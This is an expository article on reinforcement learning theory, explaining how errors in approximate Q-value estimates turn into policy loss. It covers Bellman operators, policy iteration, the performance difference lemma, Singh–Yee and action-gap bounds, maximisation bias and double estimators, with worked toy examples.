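# Conservative policy improvement with approximate value estimates: how errors in Q become policy loss, and the known bounds

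## Values, greedy policies and policy loss

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act. It follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. A standard way to improve the policy is to estimate how much reward each action would eventually bring, then switch to the actions with the highest estimates. The new policy is at least as good as the old one in every situation if the estimates are exact, but it can be much worse if they are wrong. Conservative policy improvement methods change the policy less than a full switch would, in order to guarantee something about the result. Kakade and Langford (2002) introduced an early one, conservative policy iteration (CPI), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. CPI mixes the new policy with the old.

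### A decision problem with two rooms

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking an action in a state, and probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. These weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. In what follows, the sets of states and actions are finite, and rewards lie between 0 and an upper bound $R$.

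The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from starting in $s$ and following policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in state $s$, so it averages to zero over the policy's own actions. A greedy policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state. A critic, written $\hat Q$, is a learned estimate of the Q-function.

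These values are unnormalised, as they are in all formulas from here on. Jamieson defines them the same way in slides for a 2026 University of Washington course; with rewards of at most 1, they range from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Kakade and Langford multiply every value by $1-\gamma$, so their values lie between 0 and $R$. Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019) use the same scaling in their draft textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. Switching conventions doesn't change a formula that relates values only to other values, in proportion, but it adds or removes factors of $1-\gamma$ in one that compares a value with the reward ceiling $R$. Bounds given here may therefore differ by such factors from those in Kakade and Langford's 2002 paper.

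A toy problem with two rooms, left and right, shows most of what can happen. Staying in the left room gives a reward of 1 per step, staying in the right room gives 2, and crossing between them gives 0. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. The first policy, $\pi_0$, stays in the left room and crosses back to it from the right room. Its value is $1/(1-0.9)=10$ in the left room and $0+0.9\times10=9$ in the right room. Staying in the right room for one step and then following $\pi_0$ is worth $2+0.9\times9=10.1$, an advantage of $+1.1$. Crossing from left to right is worth $0.9\times9=8.1$, an advantage of $-1.9$, because $\pi_0$ would immediately cross back.

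### The Bellman operators

Values satisfy a consistency condition: the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. The Bellman operators turn that condition into a map from one table of values to another. For a policy $\pi$, and for the best action in each state, they are

$$(T^\pi V)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big],$$

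$$(TV)(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big].$$

The same construction works on Q-functions. Both operators are monotone, meaning that if some entries of $V$ increase and none decrease, no entry of the output decreases. This holds because $V$ enters only through averages with nonnegative weights.

Both are also contractions in the sup-norm $\|V\|_\infty$, the largest absolute entry of $V$. For $T$, this means that $\|TV_1-TV_2\|_\infty\le\gamma\|V_1-V_2\|_\infty$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a short proof. In any state $s$, the action that is best for $V_1$ is also available under $V_2$, though it may not be the best choice there, so using it for both gives an upper bound on $(TV_1)(s)-(TV_2)(s)$. The rewards cancel, leaving $\gamma$ times an average of $V_1-V_2$, which is at most $\gamma\|V_1-V_2\|_\infty$. Swapping $V_1$ and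 $V_2$ gives the same bound in the other direction.

A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the contraction repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. The fixed point of $T^\pi$ is $V^\pi$. The fixed point of $T$ is $V^*$, the highest value any policy can reach, including policies that randomise or remember the past, and a greedy policy for $V^*$ attains it in every state. Applying $T$ repeatedly is called value iteration. In the two rooms, $V^*$ is 18 on the left and 20 on the right. If value iteration starts from zero everywhere, the sup-norm distance to $V^*$ is 20 at first, 18 after one application of $T$ and 16.2 after two. The distance is multiplied by 0.9 each time, which is the slowest convergence the contraction allows.

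The contraction also bounds the error of a guess $V$ without requiring knowledge of $V^*$. By the triangle inequality, $\|V-V^*\|_\infty\le\|V-TV\|_\infty+\gamma\|V-V^*\|_\infty$, and therefore $\|V-V^*\|_\infty\le\|V-TV\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. The quantity $V-TV$ is the Bellman residual. The error can be as large as the residual multiplied by the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, as it is for the all-zero guess, which has residual 2 and error 20.

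### Why exact policy iteration works

Policy iteration alternates between computing $Q^{\pi_k}$ for the current policy and making $\pi_{k+1}$ greedy with respect to it. Ronald Howard proved in 1960 that no state gets worse. The argument needs only the two properties above. Since $\pi_{k+1}$ takes the best action against $V^{\pi_k}$, and the action of $\pi_k$ was one of the candidates,

$$T^{\pi_{k+1}}V^{\pi_k}=TV^{\pi_k}\ge T^{\pi_k}V^{\pi_k}=V^{\pi_k}\quad\text{in every state.}$$

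Since $T^{\pi_{k+1}}$ is monotone, applying it repeatedly to both sides of $V^{\pi_k}\le T^{\pi_{k+1}}V^{\pi_k}$ shows that the sequence $V^{\pi_k},\ T^{\pi_{k+1}}V^{\pi_k},\ (T^{\pi_{k+1}})^2V^{\pi_k},\dots$ never decreases. The sequence converges to $V^{\pi_{k+1}}$ because the operator is a contraction, so $V^{\pi_{k+1}}\ge V^{\pi_k}$ in every state. If no state improves, then $V^{\pi_k}=TV^{\pi_k}$, and only $V^*$ satisfies this equation. Each step therefore strictly improves the value of some state unless $\pi_k$ is already optimal. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies (four in the two rooms), the process must stop at an optimal one.

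| Policy | V(left) | V(right) | Q(left, stay) | Q(left, cross) | Q(right, stay) | Q(right, cross) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀: stay left, cross back from right | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| π₁: stay in either room | 10 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 20 | 9 |
| π₂: cross from left, stay right | 18 | 20 | 17.2 | 18 | 20 | 16.2 |

The first step does not raise values in the left room, because crossing becomes attractive only once the policy in the right room has improved. The second step then switches the policy to crossing. Agarwal and colleagues show that each step multiplies the sup-norm distance between $Q^{\pi_k}$ and $Q^*$ by at most $\gamma$. In this example, the distance falls from 9.9 to 7.2 after the first step and to 0 after the second.

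That rate matches value iteration's guarantee, but policy iteration usually needs far fewer steps. The geometric progress lemma in RL Theory's lecture notes *Policy Iteration* shows that $k$ steps of policy iteration always give values at least as high as $k$ applications of $T$ from the same start. One application of $T$ to $V^{\pi_0}$ raises the right room's value from 9 to 10.1, which is the value of taking the better action once and then following $\pi_0$. One step of policy iteration raises it to 20, because the new policy takes the better action every time. Rawat reports that value iteration took 567 sweeps and policy iteration took 11 steps on an economic growth model with 1,000 states and a discount factor of 0.96. In the worst case, the number of policy iteration steps can grow exponentially with the number of states if $\gamma$ is allowed to move towards 1 as the problem grows.

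All of this relies on exact Q-values. The proof starts from the equality $T^{\pi_{k+1}}V^{\pi_k}=TV^{\pi_k}$, which holds only if $\pi_{k+1}$ picks a best action against $V^{\pi_k}$ in every state. A critic's error is harmless if it leaves that choice unchanged. If the error makes $\pi_{k+1}$ pick a worse action in some state, the equality fails there, and if that action is also worse than $\pi_k$'s action there, improvement is no longer guaranteed.

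### Measuring the damage, and where it comes from

Policy loss is the difference in expected return between an optimal policy and the policy $\pi$ from the same state, $V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)$. It can be measured at the worst state or averaged over a starting distribution $\mu$. The average policy loss is $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)$, where $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}V^\pi(s)$. For $\pi_0$, the loss is 8 from the left room and 11 from the right.

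The classical bounds use the critic's sup-norm error, $\varepsilon=\max_{s,a}|\hat Q(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a)|$. Regression keeps the error small on average, with each state-action pair weighted by its frequency $\nu(s,a)$ in the data. It does not control $\varepsilon$, which can be large even when the weighted error, $\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,|\hat Q(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a)|$, is tiny.

The natural weighting is the occupancy distribution, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

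$$d^\pi_\mu(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s\mid s_0\sim\mu,\pi).$$

A policy's discounted occupancy is the distribution of the state where a run ends if it stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. When the run starts in the left room, $\pi_0$ has occupancy 1 in the left room and 0 in the right, while the optimal policy has 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose a critic for $\pi_0$ is exact except that it estimates the value of staying in the right room as 8 instead of 10.1. Its error weighted by the occupancy of $\pi_0$ is zero, but its sup-norm error is 2.1, which is enough to make the greedy policy identical to $\pi_0$. Policy iteration therefore stops with the full loss of 8.

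One source of errors like this is misspecification. The function class may not contain the true Q-function, and more data cannot remove the error that results. Analyses in *reinforcement learning* often assume more than a good fit to $Q^*$. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that they often require that applying a Bellman operator to a function in the class gives another function in the class, at least approximately. The same paper also requires the data to cover the states and actions well enough, a condition that the critic in the example does not meet.

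Finite samples add noise even when the function class is rich enough. Rawat simulated a two-state engine-replacement problem whose Q-function has only four entries and whose optimal values are about 5.3 and 4.3. Q-learning had a sup-norm error of 0.02 after 50,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. A deep Q-network, which stores the Q-function in a neural network, had an error of 0.08 after 40,000 steps.

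The remaining source of error is specific to reinforcement learning. Unlike in ordinary regression, the agent has to build its own labels, because it observes immediate rewards but never the long-run return it wants to predict. It can follow the policy for $T$ steps and add up the rewards, but this sum is noisy and omits all later rewards. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* bound the omitted part by $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards of at most 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, pushing that bound below 0.1 takes nearly 700 steps per label. Alternatively, the agent can bootstrap, using $r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')$ as the label, where $\hat Q$ is an earlier estimate. Each label then needs only one step, but errors in the earlier estimate carry over into the next one.

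The expected squared gap between $\hat Q(s,a)$ and a bootstrapped label equals the squared Bellman residual plus the variance of the label, as *Approximate Planning* points out. If the label changes with $\hat Q$ during the fit, minimising this gap can favour functions whose labels have low variance over functions with small residuals. Fitted Q-iteration avoids this by holding the labels fixed during each regression, but errors from the previous round still carry over.

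### The performance difference lemma

To get from errors in $\hat Q$ to changes in return, one needs an exact account of what a change of policy does. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in the CPI paper, provides it. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and any starting distribution $\mu$,

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}_\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

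The advantages belong to the old policy $\pi$. The states over which the formula averages them belong to the new policy $\pi'$.

The proof is a telescoping sum. Run $\pi'$ from $s_0$, and take any bounded function $V$ of the state. Adding up the one-step surprises over the first $m+1$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t r_t-V(s_0)+\gamma^{m+1}V(s_{m+1}),$$

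because each $\gamma^{t+1}V(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the next term. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) keeps the sum finite in this way, which makes the role of discounting visible: the leftover term vanishes as $m$ grows because $\gamma<1$ and $V$ is bounded. Take expectations, let $m$ go to infinity, and group the terms by state. The right-hand side becomes $V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V(s_0)$, and the left-hand side becomes $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $T^{\pi'}V-V$ over the occupancy distribution of $\pi'$ from $s_0$. Setting $V=V^\pi$ turns $T^{\pi'}V^\pi-V^\pi$ into the expected advantage of the new policy's actions, and averaging over $s_0\sim\mu$ finishes the proof.

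*Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the lemma in terms of $T^{\pi'}V^\pi-V^\pi$. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) states it for arbitrary $V$, which is useful with a learned critic because a learned $V$ need not be the value of any policy. Some sources, including the *Approximate Planning* notes, leave the factor $1-\gamma$ out of the occupancy, which removes the $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front.

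In the two-room example, the optimal policy, starting on the left, spends 0.1 of its discounted time on the left, where its action has advantage $-1.9$ under $\pi_0$, and 0.9 on the right, where its action has advantage $+1.1$. The weighted average advantage is 0.8. Multiplying it by 10 gives 8, which is exactly the difference between the optimal policy's value of 18 and $\pi_0$'s value of 10.

Howard's theorem follows as a special case. With exact Q-values, the greedy action has a nonnegative advantage in every state, so the average is nonnegative whatever the weights, and there is no need to know which states the new policy will visit. When the Q-values contain errors, some of those advantages may be negative, and the sign of the average then depends on the weights. But the weights depend on the new policy, while the data come from the old one. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity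 of Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that an agent's actions help determine what information it receives. Running the new policy would reveal its occupancy, but would require deploying it before knowing whether it is any good.

Averaging over the old policy's states instead gives what Kakade and Langford call the policy advantage, which can have the wrong sign. In the comparison just made, $\pi_0$ never leaves the left room, so the optimal policy's average advantage over its states is $-1.9$. This gives a predicted loss of 19, but the actual change is a gain of 8. Predicting a gain when the change is actually a loss is more dangerous. Suppose the old policy is $\pi_1$, which stays wherever it is and again starts on the left, and a critic is correct about the left room but has the two actions in the right room the wrong way round. The greedy policy repeatedly crosses to the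 right (true advantage $+8$) and back (true advantage $-11$), and earns nothing. Averaged over the states that $\pi_1$ visits, the predicted gain is 80, but the value actually falls from 10 to 0.

One might hope to dodge the problem by rearranging the lemma. *Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) gives a second form, which follows from exchanging the two policies:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_\mu}\sum_a\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\pi'}(s,a).$$

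The states now come from the old policy, so data for them are plentiful, but the Q-function is the new policy's. For $\pi_0$ and the optimal policy, the formula correctly gives $10\times(18-17.2)=8$, but neither 18 nor 17.2 can be measured by watching $\pi_0$. Predicting the gain from old data requires either keeping the new policy close enough to the old one that their occupancies nearly agree, or assuming a limit on how much more often the new policy can visit a state than that state appears in the data (a concentrability coefficient).

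## How one greedy step turns Q-error into policy loss

If the Q-values are exact, switching to the greedy policy never lowers the value of any state. If the critic is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, a greedy choice can lose up to $2\varepsilon$ in value. The new policy may incur that loss at every step, so the classical bounds multiply it by the effective horizon.

### Loss against an optimal policy

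Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, start from a state-value critic $\hat V$ that lies within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ in every state. The agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, so it can look one step ahead and take the action with the highest $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{y}P(y\mid s,a)\hat V(y)$. Call this policy $\hat\pi$ and its loss $L(s)=V^*(s)-V^{\hat\pi}(s)$. Let $z$ be the state with the largest loss, $a$ an optimal action there, and $b$ the action that $\hat\pi$ takes. Since $b$ looked at least as good as $a$,

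$$r(z,a)+\gamma\sum_y P(y\mid z,a)\hat V(y)\ \le\ r(z,b)+\gamma\sum_y P(y\mid z,b)\hat V(y).$$

Putting $V^*-\varepsilon$ in place of $\hat V$ on the left can only lower that side, and putting $V^*+\varepsilon$ on the right can only raise it, so the inequality survives. Rearranging gives

$$r(z,a)-r(z,b)\ \le\ 2\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma\sum_y\big[P(y\mid z,b)-P(y\mid z,a)\big]V^*(y).$$

The loss in $z$ is, by definition,

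$$L(z)=r(z,a)-r(z,b)+\gamma\sum_y\big[P(y\mid z,a)V^*(y)-P(y\mid z,b)V^{\hat\pi}(y)\big].$$

Substituting the first expression into the second cancels the terms in $P(y\mid z,a)$ and leaves

$$L(z)\ \le\ 2\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma\sum_y P(y\mid z,b)L(y)\ \le\ 2\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma L(z),\qquad\text{so}\qquad L(z)\le\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Acting greedily on a critic $\hat Q$ within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$ requires no model. If $z$ is the state with the largest loss, $a$ is the optimal action there and $b$ is the greedy action, then $\hat Q(z,b)\ge\hat Q(z,a)$, so $Q^*(z,a)-Q^*(z,b)\le2\varepsilon$. The loss $L(z)$ is this difference plus $\gamma$ times the average loss in the next state, which is at most $L(z)$. Hence $L(z)\le2\varepsilon+\gamma L(z)$, which gives the bound $L(z)\le2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The corresponding bound for a value estimate $\hat V$ has an extra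 factor of $\gamma$ because errors in $\hat V$ enter one step later, after discounting, while errors in $\hat Q$ affect the choice of action directly.

Other errors add to the bound in the same way. If the agent's rewards are also wrong by up to $\eta$, Singh and Yee's bound rises to $(2\gamma\varepsilon+2\eta)/(1-\gamma)$. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* cover an agent that doesn't find the exact maximum. If its choice falls short by up to $\xi$ in the one-step lookahead, the bound increases by $\xi/(1-\gamma)$.

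Computing $\varepsilon$ requires knowing $V^*$, but with a model one can compute the largest Bellman residual, $\delta=\|\hat V-T\hat V\|_\infty$, and $\varepsilon\le\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Singh and Yee substitute this into their bound and get $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. The second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ can be avoided. Because $T^{\hat\pi}\hat V=T\hat V$, $V^{\hat\pi}$ also lies within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of $\hat V$, so by the triangle inequality the loss is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the two bounds are 198 and 2. The first is useless because no policy can lose more than 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

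The $Q^*$ bound can be uninformative too. Rewards between 0 and $R$ limit any loss to $R/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound adds nothing once $\varepsilon$ reaches $R/2$. At $\gamma=0.99$, $R/2$ is half a percent of the value range. A policy can also fail completely and still have a small loss, as Singh and Yee point out. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps from the start, then at $\gamma=0.9$ the optimal policy's value at the start is about 0.00003, and a policy that never reaches the goal loses no more than that.

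### Loss against the current policy

Policy iteration doesn't have an estimate of $V^*$. It has an estimate of $V^\pi$ for the current policy, and the practical worry is that the next policy will be worse than this one. Let $\hat V$ lie within $\varepsilon$ of $V^\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be greedy for $\hat V$. In every state,

$$T^{\pi'}V^\pi\ \ge\ T^{\pi'}\hat V-\gamma\varepsilon\ =\ T\hat V-\gamma\varepsilon\ \ge\ T^{\pi}\hat V-\gamma\varepsilon\ \ge\ T^\pi V^\pi-2\gamma\varepsilon\ =\ V^\pi-2\gamma\varepsilon.$$

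The first and last inequalities follow from the contraction property, and the middle one from the maximum in $T$.

The chain shows that the new policy's expected advantage over $\pi$ is at least $-2\gamma\varepsilon$ in every state. The performance difference lemma averages these advantages over the states that $\pi'$ visits, and no choice of weights can push the average below $-2\gamma\varepsilon$. Therefore

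$$V^{\pi'}\ \ge\ V^\pi-\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{in every state,}$$

and the same argument for a $\hat Q$ within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^\pi$ gives a drop of at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A sup-norm error thus removes the difficulty of not knowing where the new policy will go, at the price of demanding accuracy everywhere.

The formulas match Singh and Yee's, but the guarantee is a different one. It limits how far $\pi'$ can fall below $\pi$, and $\pi$ may itself be far from optimal. It also leaves out the gains. With a Q-critic, the greedy action's true advantage is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best available, so

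$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}_{s_0}}\Big[\max_a A^\pi(s,a)-2\varepsilon\Big].$$

Early in training, many states offer advantages well above $2\varepsilon$, so a greedy step improves the policy even with a mediocre critic. Near an optimum, the available advantages approach zero and are too small to offset the $2\varepsilon$, so a greedy step can make the policy worse. Repeating such steps can compound the loss.

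### Errors that reorder actions

The worst case can occur with only one state. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 per step, action B gives 0.8, both return to the same state, and $\gamma=0.9$. Then $Q^*(A)=10$ and $Q^*(B)=0.8+0.9\times10=9.8$, a gap of 0.2. The most harmful critic with error $\varepsilon$ underestimates A by $\varepsilon$ and overestimates B by $\varepsilon$.

| Error ε | Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Loss | Bound 2ε/(1−γ) |
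|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.95 | 9.85 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.09 | 9.91 | 9.89 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.11 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0.50 | 9.50 | 10.30 | 2 | 10.0 |

As long as the gap exceeds $2\varepsilon$, the critic ranks the two actions correctly and the loss is zero. When $2\varepsilon$ just exceeds the gap, the greedy policy takes B forever and earns 8 instead of 10, so an error of about 1% of the value causes a 20% loss. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.1 from above, the bound falls to 2, which is the actual loss, so no smaller constant works without further assumptions. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the bound equals the full value range. If the current policy always takes A, then $Q^\pi$ equals $Q^*$ here, so the bound on the drop below the current policy is also tight.

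A two-state example reaches the $V^*$ bound. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of $c-2\gamma\varepsilon$ or move to the second state for a reward of $c$. The second state gives a reward of $c$ at every step, and the agent never leaves it. If $\hat V$ is $\varepsilon$ too high in the first state and $\varepsilon$ too low in the second, the two actions have equal estimated value. A policy that breaks the tie by staying loses $2\gamma\varepsilon$ at every step.

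A large error can also be harmless. Adding 1,000 to both estimates in the table changes neither greedy choice. If the critic's error is $e(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)$, the proof uses only the difference $e(s,b)-e(s,a)$, so $2\varepsilon$ can be replaced by the largest difference between the errors of two actions in the same state. For a state-value critic, an offset must be the same in all states to be harmless, because different actions can lead to different next states.

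### Action gaps and faster rates

The bound is pessimistic when few states have gaps small enough for the critic to get wrong. In 2011 Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a rate for problems with two actions. Let $g(s)=|Q^*(s,1)-Q^*(s,2)|$, and assume constants $c$ and $\zeta\ge0$ such that

$$\Pr\big(0<g(s)\le t\big)\le c\,t^{\zeta}\quad\text{for all }t>0,$$

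where the optimal policy's long-run visits determine the weight of each state. A larger $\zeta$ means fewer near-ties. Exact ties don't count, because either action is then optimal.

The proof splits the loss in a state into the immediate loss from a wrong choice, $Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*(s,\hat\pi(s))$, and $\gamma$ times the expected loss in the next state. A wrong choice is possible only where the gap is at most $2\varepsilon$, and it loses at most $2\varepsilon$, so the average immediate loss is at most $2\varepsilon\cdot c(2\varepsilon)^\zeta$. Summing the discounted future losses introduces a concentrability coefficient $C$, because $\hat\pi$ may visit near-tie states more often than the optimal policy does. The average loss is therefore at most $c\,C\,(2\varepsilon)^{1+\zeta}$.

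If gaps are uniform between 0 and 1, then $\zeta=1$. An error of 0.05 can cause mistakes in at most 10% of states, each losing at most 0.1, so the average immediate loss is at most 0.01. Halving the error divides this bound by four. With $\zeta=0$ and $c=1$, the assumption always holds and the bound is again proportional to $\varepsilon$. In Farahmand's example of value iteration on a 500-state random walk with $\gamma=0.95$, the error shrank like $\gamma^k$ after $k$ iterations and the policy loss roughly like $\gamma^{1.85k}$. After 50 iterations, these factors are 0.077 and 0.009.

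The speed-up is smaller when the error is small only on average. Farahmand's exponent for $p$-norm error is $p(1+\zeta)/(p+\zeta)$. This is 4/3 instead of 2 for root-mean-square error with $\zeta=1$, and it is 1 for mean absolute error, which means no speed-up.

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) states the gap assumption for $Q^\pi$, the version a policy-improvement step needs. Its algorithm also uses the gap in training, fitting a policy by classification and weighting each mistake by the estimated loss in value.

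Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allow any finite number of actions and measure the gap between the best action and the best suboptimal one. If errors beyond a scale $a_n$ are exponentially unlikely at each state-action pair, where $n$ is the number of observed transitions, the expected loss shrinks like $a_n^{1+\zeta}$. They argue that one should generally expect $\zeta=1$ with continuous states. For linear fitted Q-iteration, $a_n$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the loss then falls like $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ in earlier analyses. With finitely many states, the nonzero gaps are bounded away from zero, so the loss eventually falls exponentially in $n$, though a tiny gap can delay this for a long time.

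The simulation had a two-dimensional state, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$. Over sample sizes from 64 to 512, with 70 runs at each, the log-log slope of loss against sample size was $-0.96\pm0.08$ (a 75% interval), close to $-1$ and far from $-0.5$. This is only one simulated problem, and its linear function class fits exactly. The theory also assumes an exact fit, as well as data that cover the relevant features.

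*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) places the margin condition on the learned iterates, because a gap in $Q^*$ doesn't guarantee a gap in the iterates. If an iterate lies within $cu$ of $Q^*$, a gap of at most $u$ in the iterate implies a gap of at most $(1+2c)u$ in $Q^*$, so a margin condition on $Q^*$ carries over to the iterate with a worse constant. This works only if $Q^*$ has no exact ties, since a small error turns a harmless tie into a small positive gap.

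With continuous actions, the gap is typically zero because actions next to the best one are almost as good. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) replaces the gap with a growth condition, which requires an action at distance $x$ from the optimal set to be worse by at least a multiple of $x^p$ and allows that multiple to be small in only a few states. Suppose the value falls by at least $gx^2$ at distance $x$ from the optimum, and the critic's error changes by at most $\eta$ per unit of action. The greedy action then lies within $\eta/g$ of the optimum and loses at most $\eta^2/g$ in value, which is again quadratic in the size of the error.

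The other setting is fast control. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that evolves continuously while the agent picks an action every $\Delta t$ seconds. Each action acts for only $\Delta t$, so advantages shrink in proportion to $\Delta t$, while values do not. As $\Delta t$ shrinks, a critic of fixed accuracy eventually cannot rank the actions. One response is to rescale the advantages, as Baird's advantage updating did in the 1990s. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) instead changes the Bellman operator to widen the action gaps while keeping an optimal policy optimal, and its experiments link wider gaps to better greedy policies.

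### Why the maximum is too high

So far the errors could be anything up to $\varepsilon$. Random errors with mean zero do something more specific, because the greedy step tends to pick actions whose errors are positive. The maximum is a convex function, so Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_a\hat Q(s,a)]\ge\max_a\mathbb{E}[\hat Q(s,a)]$. The difference is the maximisation bias. For ten equally good actions with independent standard normal errors, it is about 1.54. Rawat simulated other cases:

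| Actions | Equal values, error s.d. 1 | Best action ahead by 1, error s.d. 1 | Best action ahead by 1, error s.d. 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.16 | 0.005 |

The bias nearly vanishes once the gap is several times the noise. It grows slowly with the number of actions, but a team of $N$ agents with $k$ actions each has $k^N$ joint actions. The upper bound on the bias in *QSIM* (2026) grows like $\sqrt{N\ln k}$, so it doubles when the number of agents quadruples.

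Maximisation bias in a state's value harms the choice made one step earlier, through bootstrapping, rather than the choice in that state. Suppose an agent can stop, which is worth 0, or move to a state with ten actions that are each worth $-0.1$. If the ten estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest averages 1.44. At $\gamma=0.9$, moving then looks worth about 1.3. The bias raises the estimate for moving but not for stopping, so moving wrongly ranks above stopping.

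Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect in Q-learning, which moves its estimates towards bootstrapped labels. For $n$ equally good actions with independent errors uniform on $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$, the label is too high by $\gamma\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. They then considered a task with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Along the optimal path, the values of neighbouring states $L$ steps from the goal differ by only $\gamma^{L-1}-\gamma^L$, and learning should fail if the bias exceeds this difference. With five actions and a path of 60 steps, $\varepsilon$ must stay below 0.0094 even at the most favourable discount factor.

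Thrun and Schwartz simulated a robot with five actions that had to reach a goal around an obstacle. At $\gamma=0.98$, it failed completely with the best of their function approximators. With another approximator, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible return was 1. The formula is a worst case because it assumes the actions are equally good. Thrun and Schwartz expected less bias in games, where few moves are good.

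### Double estimators and twin critics

The bias arises because the same noisy numbers select the action and evaluate it. In 2010 van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, separated the two jobs. The algorithm keeps two critics, and when it updates $Q_1$ it uses the label

$$r+\gamma\,Q_2\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a')\big).$$

If the two critics' errors are independent with mean zero, $Q_2$ gives an unbiased estimate of the value of whichever action $Q_1$ selects. But that action isn't always the best one, so the label tends to be too low. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and their value estimates have standard normal errors. The true maximum is 1, and a single estimator averages 1.20. A double estimator selects the worse action 24% of the time and averages 0.76, so its bias is slightly larger.

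Some upward bias can remain in practice. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reran a textbook example by Sutton and Barto that is much like the stop-or-move problem above. Q-learning overestimated heavily, and double Q-learning still had a small positive bias after convergence.

Actor-critic methods handle continuous actions by training a second network, the actor, to find actions with high critic values. Fujimoto and colleagues found in 2018 that separating action selection from evaluation did not fully eliminate overestimation in these methods, according to *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025). Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and bootstraps from the lower estimate, $\min(Q_1,Q_2)$. For a fixed action and independent standard normal errors, this minimum is too low by 0.56 on average, which offsets some of the upward bias from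 the actor's search.

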